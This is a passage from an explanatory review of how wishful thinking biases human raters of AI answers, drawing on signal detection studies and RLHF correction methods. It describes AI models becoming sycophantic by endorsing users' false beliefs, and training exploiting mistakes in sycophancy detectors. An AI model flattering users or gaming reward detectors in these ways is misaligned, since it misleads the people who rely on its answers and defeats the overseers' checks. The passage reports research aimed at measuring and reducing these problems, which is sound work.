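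At the strongest noise level, accuracy dropped to chance and the criterion, c, still fell to 0.26. People who could no longer see the letters should have relied more on the base rate, so this much noise moved their criterion in the wrong direction. The noise levels appeared in random order, so the experiment did not test whether any effect would outlast the noise.

### Would any of this work on hope?

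These experiments tested procedures on biases that came from rarity, payoffs or instructions, and none tested a procedure on a bias that came from wanting an outcome. In most cases people had a good reason to shift their thresholds but did not shift them far enough, whereas a hopeful rater shifts hers without a good reason.

The closest evidence comes from Leong and colleagues' first experiment on hope, where participants showed the bias even though they earned money for accurate answers and knew that the bets were uninformed. Every participant had both the incentive and this knowledge, so both may have reduced the bias without removing it. Wolf and colleagues did not test their control of gaze on people who hoped for an outcome.

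Whether a procedure from perception experiments would also work for people rating AI answers probably depends on how hope affects their threshold. If a hopeful rater overestimates how often pleasing answers are correct, feedback could teach her the true rate. If agreeing feels good, she may already know the true rate, and a penalty for accepting wrong answers would make more sense. If the answer looks better supported to her than it is, neither feedback nor a penalty would address the cause.

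Most of these procedures also move the criterion for everything a person judges. Suppose a rater with d′ = 1 has a criterion of −0.15 for pleasing answers and +0.15 for displeasing ones. Retraining that makes her stricter by raising both criteria by 0.3 would reduce the share of wrong pleasing answers she accepts from 36% to 26%, but it would also reduce the share of correct displeasing answers she accepts from 64% to 52%. The gap between her two criteria would stay the same, and if she compared answers in pairs, her preference for the pleasing one would not change.

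To close that gap, a rater would have to become stricter about pleasing answers only. Kantner and colleagues' students managed something similar when they used one criterion for the city and another for its outskirts, but they could tell which to apply from the background of each picture. A rater would have to recognise for herself which answers she wanted to be true.

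## What has reduced biased thresholds when people judge applicants?

People who choose applicants for a job or a college place may accept those they find appealing with weaker qualifications than they require of everyone else, so they too may need to become stricter only with the applicants they find appealing. Social psychologists have tested ways to correct this bias in volunteers and paid online workers, mostly from North America.

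### Choosing members for an honour society

Axt, Nguyen and Nosek introduced the Judgment Bias Task in 2018. Participants choose members for an imaginary academic honour society from 64 applications. Each application lists a science grade, a humanities grade, the strength of the recommendation letters and an interview score, and most versions of the task add a photo of a smiling student. Participants see each application for one second, then go through them all again and accept or reject each one. They are told to accept about half.

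The task has right answers because the researchers convert each qualification to a four-point scale and add the scores. The better applicants total 14 and the worse ones 13. A student with 3.8 in science, 3.3 in humanities, "good" letters (worth 3) and an interview score of 97.5 out of 100 (worth 3.9) totals 14 and deserves a place. Attractive faces are equally common among better and worse applicants, so attractiveness doesn't help identify who is qualified.

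Accepting a better applicant is a hit, and accepting a worse one is a false acceptance. The researchers calculate c separately for attractive and less attractive applicants and measure bias as the difference, which is positive when people are more lenient towards attractive applicants.

Judging applicants resembles rating AI answers in some ways. A rater also has to combine several criteria, such as accuracy, completeness and source quality, while ignoring something appealing that should not count.

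### Hiding the photo, taking more time and giving a warning

Axt and Lai, in *Reducing Discrimination*, report eight experiments with 7,921 volunteers, seven of them using this task. In one control group, d′ averaged 1.00, and c averaged −0.09 for attractive applicants and 0.02 for less attractive ones. A person with these averages would accept 34% of worse-qualified applicants with attractive faces and 30% of those with less attractive faces. The bias, a difference in c of 0.11, is about half the difference that hope produced in Leong and colleagues' first picture experiment.

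Axt and Lai tested which changes reduce this bias and which reduce noise, their term for low sensitivity. The table compares each change with its own control group.

| Change | d′ without it | d′ with it | Bias without it | Bias with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo hidden | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.12 | None possible |
| Time limit of 1.8 seconds | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Compulsory wait of 4.5 seconds | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
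| Request to think hard | 1.01 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Warning about attractiveness | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Warning and compulsory wait | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Hiding the photo was bound to remove the bias towards attractive applicants, because people could no longer see who was attractive. People also judged the qualifications better, which is more informative. Hiding a logo that showed an applicant's political party had a similar effect, raising d′ from 1.12 to 1.22. An average shift of 0.12 in favour of attractive applicants would by itself lower d′ by less than 0.01, so the photos probably worsened judgments mainly by drawing attention away from the grades.

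Extra time improved d′, but the fall in bias from 0.13 to 0.09 was not statistically significant, though the experiment could not rule out a small benefit. Time limits also left bias unchanged in a different task, where people had a fraction of a second to decide whether to shoot a man who might be holding a gun. People were more ready to shoot Black men than white men under all three limits, and the shortest limit mainly made them less accurate.

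The warning had the opposite effect. The researchers told participants that decision-makers tend to be easier on attractive applicants and asked them to avoid this. Participants' criterion for attractive applicants rose from −0.09 to −0.03, and their criterion for the others fell from 0.02 to −0.02. They were no better at recognising qualified applicants, but they held both groups to almost the same standard. General retraining on perception tasks does not provide this selective correction.

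Participants who got both the warning and the wait improved on both measures. The bias result is solid, but the evidence that the wait added anything to the warning is weaker. Axt and Lai doubled their sample after an inconclusive first round, and the difference in d′ between warned participants who waited and those who didn't was still borderline after they corrected for analyzing the data twice.

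### How the warning and the extra time work

Axt and Johnson (2021), in *Understanding mechanisms behind discrimination using diffusion decision modeling*, fitted the drift diffusion model to three of these experiments and to a new one with 1,408 people. An attractive face moved the starting point towards "accept", from 48.3% to 49.3% of the way between the boundaries. It also added a steady push to the drift, which in the three earlier experiments was about a tenth as large as the difference in drift between better and worse applicants.

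The warning reduced the push from an attractive face but did not consistently change the head start. Asking people to think hard moved the boundaries further apart, so they gathered more evidence before deciding. Time pressure moved the boundaries much closer together, which explains the drop in accuracy. It also made the push stronger but gave it less time to act, which may be why the measured bias stayed the same.

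In the new experiment, the warning reduced the bias without removing it. Control participants accepted 55% of attractive applicants and 49% of the others, while warned participants accepted 53% and 50%. So it was probably partly due to chance that the bias disappeared completely in Axt and Lai's experiment.

Axt and Johnson could not tell whether people treated attractiveness as an extra qualification or whether an attractive face made the same grades look more impressive. The same uncertainty arises when an AI answer pleases a rater.

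### Why the warning has to name the bias

Axt and Lai also describe earlier work by Axt and Nosek on four ways to reduce the bias: warning people about it, having them commit to being objective, making them feel accountable and giving them an if-then plan for handling it. All four reduced the bias, but only when participants learned that the applicants would differ in physical attractiveness. Mentioning only "irrelevant characteristics" was not enough. None of the four had a significant effect on d′.

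People may need this information because they do not notice what is influencing them. In Axt and Lai's last experiment, 89% of the control group said they had not wanted to use attractiveness in their decisions. They already wanted to be fair, so an appeal to fairness added nothing new, while a specific warning identified what to correct.

Such a warning may not reduce any other bias. In earlier research with the same task, a warning about attractiveness did not stop people from favouring applicants from their own political party. Similarly, a rater who has learned to watch for flattery might still be too lenient towards answers that match her politics.

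### Thirty exercises in one contest

A method that works without naming the bias would be more widely useful. Roy, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment*, invited researchers to submit exercises for people to do before judging applicants. Each exercise had to take less than seven minutes, leave the judging task unchanged and never mention physical attractiveness. Thirty teams entered, and 90% included someone who had published on stereotypes, prejudice or discrimination. More than 20,000 people took part over four rounds.

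Nine exercises seemed to help in the first round, but only four of the thirty held up in the second, which used paid participants. The table gives second-round results for those four, the control group, and an exercise that reduced the bias but made people less accurate.

| Exercise | d′ | Bias | Applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1.02 | 0.12 | 51% |
| Two-out-of-three rule | 1.87 | 0.02 | 48% |
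| Criteria reinforcement | 1.62 | 0.01 | 39% |
| Criteria from mean values | 1.04 | 0.04 | 48% |
| Trial-and-error feedback | 1.11 | 0.08 | 51% |
| Propositional-statistical learning | 0.79 | 0.004 | 52% |

The two-out-of-three rule worked best. Participants learned to accept anyone who met at least two of three conditions: a science grade above 3.3, excellent letters and an interview score above 80. They practised on three applications with feedback. Their accuracy was 80%, compared with 68% in the control group, and most of the bias disappeared.

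The gain in d′ is less impressive than it looks. Entrants could study the applications in advance, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the successful exercises depended on the task having correct answers. A simple rule that closely matches the scoring key is bound to help, but employers rarely have such a key, and neither do companies that collect ratings of essays or advice.

In the criteria reinforcement exercise, participants saw the average for each qualification and learned to accept applicants who were above average overall. This almost removed the bias but also made participants much stricter, with a c of about 0.38 for both groups. A participant with average results would accept 12% of the worse applicants, down from 32% in the control group, but would reject 33% of the better ones, up from 29%. A company that looked only at the difference between the two groups' criteria would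 miss the increase in strictness.

Participants who did the propositional-statistical learning exercise became fairer but less accurate. Their rule was to accept applicants with a science grade above 3.5 and an interview score above 75, and to accept those who came "reasonably close" if their humanities grade was also above 3.5. Roy and colleagues calculate that following this rule should have produced about 70% accuracy, but participants reached 64.5%. The rule may have been too complicated, or too vague about what counted as close. Random guessing could not explain all of the fall in bias, because if it had reduced the bias in the same proportion as d′, the bias would still have been about 0.09.

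In the mean-values exercise, people estimated the average for each qualification and then wrote their own rule. Their rules did not make them more accurate, but the bias fell to 0.04. Committing to a rule can therefore make people more even-handed even if it is no better than their usual judgment. It isn't clear why this exercise worked, because two similar ones in which people set their own minimum scores had no reliable effect.

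Feedback alone did little to reduce bias, although it had moved the criterion a lot in perception tasks. Participants practised on 32 applications and learned after each one whether they were right. Their d′ rose slightly, but the fall in bias from 0.12 to 0.08 was not statistically significant. When Roy and colleagues combined the three rounds that involved only attractiveness, they found a very small reduction in bias.

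### What failed in the contest

Both exercises meant to make people feel accountable failed. In one, participants learned they would have to justify a decision afterwards. In the other, they read instructions like those a judge gives a jury. Seven exercises that raised awareness of bias in general also had no lasting effect. They included a lesson on why people overlook their own biases and a moral argument for fair selection, matched to each participant's politics.

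One of these exercises described how orchestras had hidden musicians behind screens at auditions, then invited participants to cover each photo with a hand. Covering the photos would have removed the bias completely, but the bias was 0.10 with or without the exercise, so most participants probably never did it. They may have seen no need, since 83% to 85% of people in the control groups believed they had not used attractiveness.

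These failures do not contradict Axt and Lai's result, because the contest rules prohibited the kind of warning that worked in their study. But the failures suggest that a general reminder to be objective is unlikely to do much. Roy and colleagues did not check whether participants had absorbed each lesson, so some of the ideas might work if taught more effectively.

### Political loyalty and hiring experience

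The third round tested the four successful exercises on 2,006 American Democrats and Republicans and showed each applicant's party beside the photo. In the control group, c was −0.18 for applicants from the participant's own party and 0.18 for those from the other party. This political bias of 0.36 was over four times the group's bias towards attractive applicants.

The two-out-of-three rule reduced the political bias to about 0.07, and criteria reinforcement reduced it to about 0.05. The bias was still about 0.17 with self-written rules, and feedback had no significant effect on it. The exercises had not mentioned politics, so a good rule can reduce a bias even if nobody points it out. Participants still slightly favored their own party even with the best rules.

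The 2,162 participants in the fourth round all said they had experience of hiring. Without an exercise, they favoured attractive applicants about as much as other participants had, with a bias of 0.10. The two-out-of-three rule reduced the bias to 0.02.

All these decisions were hypothetical, and participants made them immediately after the exercise. Roy and colleagues did not test how long the effects last. A simple rule may be easy to remember, especially with a reminder, but someone who rates answers for months might stop following it.

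### People are poor at predicting what will work

Most of the experts in the contest submitted exercises that failed, and people without expertise are also bad at predicting what reduces bias. In three surveys, 902 people read the materials for six exercises and predicted which would reduce favouritism towards attractive applicants. In two experiments, 6,292 others then did the task, most after doing one of the exercises.

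Only two exercises helped, and only one of them reduced the bias. An if-then plan to ignore applicants' faces reduced it from 0.13 to 0.01 in the first experiment and from 0.16 to 0.07 in the second. A compulsory wait of four seconds raised d′ in both experiments but did not reduce the bias. Fewer than 1% of the people surveyed picked exactly these two exercises, compared with the 1.6% expected if they had tossed a coin for each exercise.

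Having people write down their criteria and commit to them had no significant effect, although it was the most popular choice and 61% to 80% of respondents expected it to work, depending on the survey. A lesson on confirmation bias, a warning that researchers would check for errors, and a $5 donation to charity for each participant among the most accurate tenth also had no significant effect.

This comparison is a little unfair to the people surveyed, because they may not have thought of better accuracy as a way to reduce favouritism. But even with the wait left out, only about 6% were right about all five of the other exercises, and 3% were wrong about all five. A company that chooses a method because it sounds convincing could easily pick one that does nothing, so it needs to measure d′ and the difference in c before and after.

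### Is an attractive face like a welcome answer?

Attractiveness seems to affect judgments much as hope does. It shifts the criterion slightly, mostly against people's intentions. In the drift diffusion model, this shift comes from a starting point slightly closer to one response and a constant bias toward that response as evidence accumulates, as it did in the picture and factory experiments. These similarities do not prove that attractiveness and hope shift the criterion for similar reasons.

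The most important difference is that participants may have liked an attractive applicant's face, but they had no stake in whether the applicant was qualified. The user with a cold wants antibiotics to work because she wants to get better. That wish could be stronger than liking a face, and it could also lead her to search for reasons to believe the answer.

Political loyalty may be a closer comparison to wanting a pleasing answer, since people care how their own side does. The larger bias in the third round fits this idea, and it is encouraging that clear rules reduced it so much. But participants could also have believed that members of their own party were more capable, so the experiment does not separate wishes from beliefs any better than the headline studies do.

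Bias from an attractive face is also easier to reduce than bias from a welcome claim. An organisation can hide an applicant's photo without losing anything relevant, because the photo is separate from the grades. In the antibiotics answer, the pleasing part is the claim that antibiotics cure colds, which the rater has to read in order to check. A warning is harder for her to apply too, because she has to work out which answers she would like to be true, whereas anyone can see which applicants are attractive.

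Finally, the researchers made attractiveness unrelated to the applicants' qualifications, so the right amount of bias was zero. Users of AI are often right, so a rater who wants to be accurate may have good reason to be somewhat more lenient towards answers that agree with the user. Using the same criterion for answers that agree and answers that disagree would then make her less accurate, unless the test had the same share of correct answers in both groups.

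## How could those who collect feedback measure and correct the shift?

To measure how much a pleasing answer sways its raters, a company could mix test pairs into their ordinary queue. Each pair contains one answer the company knows is correct and one it knows is wrong. The pairs have to look like ordinary work, because raters who recognise a test may take more care over it.

### A test that varies what the rater hopes for

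The company also has to vary which answer the rater would like to be true, and it should do so at random. Suppose the two answers disagree about which of two little-known rivers is longer. Before seeing them, the rater gets a ticket that pays $1 if one of the rivers, chosen by coin toss, is the longer one. Her choice of answer doesn't affect the ticket, but she earns a few cents if she chooses correctly. Gesiarz and colleagues' factory game gave people a stake in much the same way.

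About half of the raters will then hope that the correct answer is true, and the rest will hope that the wrong one is. Suppose the correct answer wins 86% of the time in the first group and 64% in the second. In the pairwise model, these rates equal Φ((d′ + b)/√2) and Φ((d′ − b)/√2). Write z₁ for z(86%), which is 1.08, and z₂ for z(64%), which is 0.36. Adding the two removes b, and subtracting one from the other removes d′:

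d′ = √2(z₁ + z₂)/2 = 1.0

b = √2(z₁ − z₂)/2 = 0.5

Unlike the existing datasets, this test can separate hope from a shared misconception or from better writing, because both groups see the same two answers. Suppose the correct answer is also better written, which adds 0.3 to its appeal. Its win rates in the two groups rise to 90% and 71%, and the formulas give d′ = 1.3 and b = 0.5. The estimate of b is still right, although d′ now includes the effect of the better writing. A misconception that raters share would lower both win rates, also without changing the estimate of b.

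A $1 ticket creates only a mild wish, so a worried patient's b could be much larger. The ticket also misses other reasons for siding with a user, such as politeness or a rater's idea of what her job requires. The company could include those by randomly varying what the user in the prompt believes, so that half of the raters see a user who thinks the first river is longer and half see one who thinks the second is. Comparing the results with those from the ticket would show roughly how much of the preference for agreement comes from hope.

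For thumbs-up ratings, the company would show raters one answer at a time and compare their acceptance threshold, c, for pleasing and displeasing answers, as Gawronski and colleagues do for congenial and uncongenial headlines.

### How many test pairs a company needs

With 100 choices in each group, the 95% interval around a b of 0.5 runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. With 400 in each, it runs from 0.36 to 0.64. A b of 0.2, near the low end of what the picture experiments suggest, is harder to detect, and the company would need about 375 choices in each group for an 80% chance of doing so. A large workforce could easily supply that many, but one person would struggle to. If a single rater judged 25 pairs of each kind, the interval around her b would be more than one unit wide. The company could therefore measure the shift across a pool of raters well before it had enough choices from each rater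 to identify the biased ones.

These figures assume that the choices are independent, but raters who share an employer, a training course or a work shift may lean the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* illustrates the problem with a standard formula from survey research, which divides the number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of each group of raters and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation for AI feedback. The crossed test avoids part of the problem, because a group that is better at the task wins more often in both conditions and its skill largely cancels out of b, but a shared liking for pleasing answers does not cancel.

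The test pairs should also include subtle mistakes, where b is most likely to exceed d′. A harder problem is that a company can only be sure of the correct answer to questions somebody can check, and it needs human ratings least for those questions. It would have to assume that b is similar for questions nobody can check.

Unequal bell curves should have only a modest effect on these estimates. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that in studies of human recognition memory, one curve is typically about 0.8 times as wide as the other. If that held for AI answers, and the wider curve had a standard deviation of 1, both estimates would shrink by about 9%, to d′ = 0.92 and b = 0.46. Their ratio would stay the same, so the company would still predict correctly whether training favours corrections. Unequal widths are a bigger problem for thumbs-up ratings, so the company should also ask those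 raters how confident they are and plot the ROC.

### Questions with no settled answer

Much of the feedback companies collect is about advice, where nobody can say which answer is correct. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) describes a test for such topics. The researchers first ask a model neutrally whether something is good or bad, then ask again as a user who prefers the opposite view but offers no new argument. They count the second answer as sycophantic if the model changes sides.

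The same idea works for raters. Suppose one piece of advice beats another 60% of the time when the user in the prompt already leans towards it, and 40% of the time when she leans the other way. The formula gives a b of 0.36. This doesn't require a correct answer, because b depends only on the difference between the two win rates. But without a correct answer the company can't calculate d′, so it has no way to tell whether the raters are good judges.

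It is also less clear that a positive b is a mistake here. A person who says she hates gyms should get different advice about exercise, and a rater should take that into account. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, raise a similar difficulty about fairness, where researchers have to choose a standard before they can count errors. A company would first have to decide for which questions the user's wishes are a legitimate reason to prefer an answer. The grader in *From Preference Data to Personalization* at least has separate labels for claims that rest on values or faith and for personal experiences that nobody else can check.

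### Which existing proposals have data?

In a theoretical account, Langer and colleagues apply signal detection theory to people who oversee AI systems in high-risk settings. They discuss how features of the task, the system and the person could affect an overseer's sensitivity and criterion.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment on 290 people in Britain. Participants solved 20 puzzles, deciding in each whether a set of 16 words contained a certain theme. Some worked alone, while others saw a recommendation from GPT-4 that was right 70% of the time. The recommendation lowered their criterion for saying the theme was present by 0.19, or by 0.34 when it came with an explanation. Neither overall accuracy nor d′, which measures how well people can tell when the theme is present, differed significantly between the groups. People who could explore the evidence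 but got no recommendation had about the same criterion as those who worked alone. People who knew more about such puzzles had a higher d′, but their criterion was no different.

Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, which may be too harsh. The estimated baseline c was 1.16, which is very strict, so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. The experiment is still relevant to AI feedback because Sharma and colleagues list helping human raters as a possible remedy for sycophancy. A company that offers such help should check how that help affects c.

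One proposal would also measure the judges of AI debates this way. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. The judge would rate each smaller claim in the debate and say how confident she is, so that one debate yields many trials for calculating her d′. A third AI system would flag claims that seem designed to exploit human biases. There are no data on this plan yet, and nobody knows whether an AI system could reliably spot such claims in a long argument.

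*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, also a plan, suggests that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and postpone advice. If so, this preference should grow as they see more distressing material. Models trained on their choices should become warmer mainly when users describe a crisis or a loss, and hardly at all on neutral questions. Outsiders can check public models for this uneven warmth, but only companies have the records needed to check whether raters' preferences change with exposure. Adding test pairs to a company's audit would show whether strained raters had a higher b or a lower d′.

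*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines raters' consistency by comparing the scores the same person gave to two similar prompts on a 100-point scale. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases in one public dataset, PRISM, and 36% in another, PluriHarms. One person gave the same exchange of greetings a 10, a 50 and a 100 on different occasions. Another judged a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems to be as harmful as possible, and gave a reworded version a zero.

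In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters judged content less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased in one direction. Carelessness may be a simpler explanation, because careless scores on a 100-point scale average near the middle and would pull down the ratings of content that careful raters put near the top. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

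Any company could cheaply check raters' consistency by repeating items, but this wouldn't reveal a liking for pleasing answers, because a rater who always sides with the user is consistent. Methods that compare raters have a similar weakness. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability from disagreements, without known answers, by assuming that a true preference lies behind them. If most raters chose the pleasing wrong answer, such a method could treat their choice as the true preference and give low reliability scores to the few who didn't.

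### Changing what raters see and do

A company could hide the user's stance from raters. In the antibiotics example, the rater would see only a question about whether antibiotics help with colds, so she couldn't side with the user out of politeness. But the answers may reveal the user's stance, for instance by opening with "You're right", and a rater who has a cold herself may still hope that antibiotics work.

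Hiding the user's stance also removes context that raters need. A rater who doesn't know that the user has already tried the obvious remedy cannot recognise the more useful answer, and one who never sees the user's mistake cannot judge whether the assistant corrected it kindly. The company could ask one person to judge correctness without the stance and another to judge helpfulness with it, but this would roughly double the work. Nobody appears to have measured b with the stance shown and with it hidden.

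Having someone other than the prompt's writer do the rating might also help, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture. A company could test this by having prompt writers and strangers rate the same pairs, then comparing b between the two groups. Strangers would cost more, know less about what the writer meant and delay multi-turn conversations. They would also have to judge from their own point of view instead of the user's.

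Fixed criteria have better support from the laboratory, where a simple rule removed most of the bias towards attractive applicants. A rater might have to say whether each factual claim is right and whether the answer deals with the question before choosing a winner. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) similarly suggests having people state their criteria before they commit to a choice, but for a different reason. In its experiments, annotators didn't notice when researchers had swapped their preferences.

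*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) tried out such a form on 48 conversations. Three annotators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, judged whether the user had given a cue, whether the answer had shifted to match it and whether the answer was worse as a result, and then gave an overall verdict. Any two annotators agreed on 81% to 88% of the items, depending on the question. Corrected for chance, agreement was weakest on the cue (0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect). So people can use such a form fairly consistently, but without a comparison group the pilot can't show whether it reduces bias. The form also takes time to fill in, and a poorly chosen checklist could make raters too strict or leave out what matters most.

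Telling people about the bias takes much less work. It worked for attractive faces, but the one large test with AI users is discouraging. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict, and the chatbot took their side. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot (by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust) and their wish to use it again. It had no significant effect on how right they thought they were in the conflict.

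A small benefit remains possible, since the 95% interval for that last effect runs from a fall of 0.19 standard deviations to a rise of 0.03. The banner was also weaker than the warning Axt and Lai gave, which asked people to correct for the bias. More relevant to feedback, a longer warning, which added that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being, lowered the chatbot's quality rating by 0.14 standard deviations. But every chatbot in the experiment was sycophantic, so Ibrahim and colleagues cannot tell whether people would have marked down an honest one just as much. If they would have, the warning would have made them stricter without changing which answer they prefer.

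### Changing what the model learns from the ratings

Developers can also accept biased ratings and correct for them later. *From Preference Data to Personalization* suggests sorting the data by whether the user's claim was valid, how open the user was to disagreement, and what the claim was about. It then suggests reweighting the data so that pressure to agree does not build up in cases where users need correcting. The paper does not test this on a model.

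Reweighting would help most with a reward model that scores answers only on whether they agree with the user. In the earlier example of such a model, where users were right 70% of the time, a b of 0.5 gave agreeing answers a lead in reward of 0.88. Giving equal weight to users who are right and users who are wrong would cut the lead to 0.44. To remove it, the developer would have to lower the weight on users who are right to 28%. Reweighting requires reliable labels for which claims are valid, which contested claims don't have.

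Filtering the data may also miss the cause of sycophancy. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs used to train the model OLMo 3, choosing those that seemed to contribute most to sycophancy, but found only weak effects. The same method had worked well on other unwanted behaviours. AI models wrote the answers in those pairs, so the result doesn't show how well filtering would work on human choices.

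Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep every comparison but give less weight to suspicious ones. An AI judge estimates the probability D that a person's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The weight of that comparison is then:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

θ is the probability at which the weight falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. The weight multiplies the difference in reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the reward model learns little from a choice that the judge distrusts.

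Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke errors such as the gambler's fallacy. They simulated biased raters by labelling the biased answer as preferred in a set share of comparisons. Before training, the model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct after ordinary training | Correct after weighted training |
|---|---|---|
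| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

These large improvements depend on the judge. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by one point at most for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each kind to correct the judge's systematic errors. Much of the gain therefore came from the judge and those examples, and a developer with such a good judge might not need the human choices for these questions. No human raters took part, and the researchers did not target wishful thinking.

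The weights would have to be selective about pleasing answers. A rater with d′ = 1 and b = 1.5 chooses the pleasing wrong answer 64% of the time, so the reward model would favour corrections only if her pleasing choices counted for at most a little more than half as much as her other choices. But if the judge gave every choice of an agreeing answer a tenth of the normal weight, the assistant would learn to contradict users who are right. A rater with b = 0.5 picks the agreeing answer 86% of the time when the user is right, and even that majority would not be enough. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting an AI system decide which of a person's stated preferences to believe.

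Shapira and colleagues leave the ratings alone and correct the reward. When a user has a false belief, they subtract a penalty λ from every answer that endorses it:

corrected reward = r − λA

As before, A is 1 for an endorsing answer and 0 for a correction. The smallest penalty that stops training from making the assistant more sycophantic is:

λ = max{0, ln(m₁/m₀) / β}

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's endorsing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. In the running example with b = 1.5, answers of the same kind all have the same reward, so m₁/m₀ is e^(βg) and λ equals the reward gap g, 0.57. With that penalty, the share of pleasing wrong answers stays at 30% instead of rising to 88%. If b is 0.5, corrections already have the higher reward, so the penalty is zero.

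Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing it from endorsing false beliefs more often than before. An assistant that endorses them 30% of the time before training may still do so afterward. The penalty also depends on how strongly training optimizes the model. In the earlier case where one endorsing answer in ten was absurd, very weak optimization needs no penalty, but at β = 5 the formula gives a penalty of 0.38.

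The harder requirement is to detect agreement reliably and to know when the user's belief is false. Shapira and colleagues suggest detecting agreement with an AI judge, a small trained classifier or a probe that reads the model's internal activity, and warn that training may exploit the detector's mistakes. In the running example, suppose the detector misses one endorsing answer in five, perhaps because the agreement is only implied. The missed answers keep their extra 0.57, so at β = 5 the share of endorsing answers rises from 30% to 64%, and the detector would miss most of them.

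Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they report that Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest recent test. They turned Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into 329 separately scored criteria and combined the scores on 89 of them into a reward with adjustable weights. When they fitted the weights to rankings by AI models, the separate weight on sycophancy showed that the reward encouraged it. Penalising sycophancy made the trained models much less sensitive to users' stated opinions, even on topics left out of training.

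Gaebler and colleagues' detector removes the user's opinion from the prompt, has the model answer again and checks whether the substance has changed. This catches agreement that no single answer would reveal, but it requires generating extra answers for every prompt. It can also penalise a change that the user's opinion justified. Gaebler and colleagues used only AI rankings, so they have not shown that the method would undo a preference that came from human raters.
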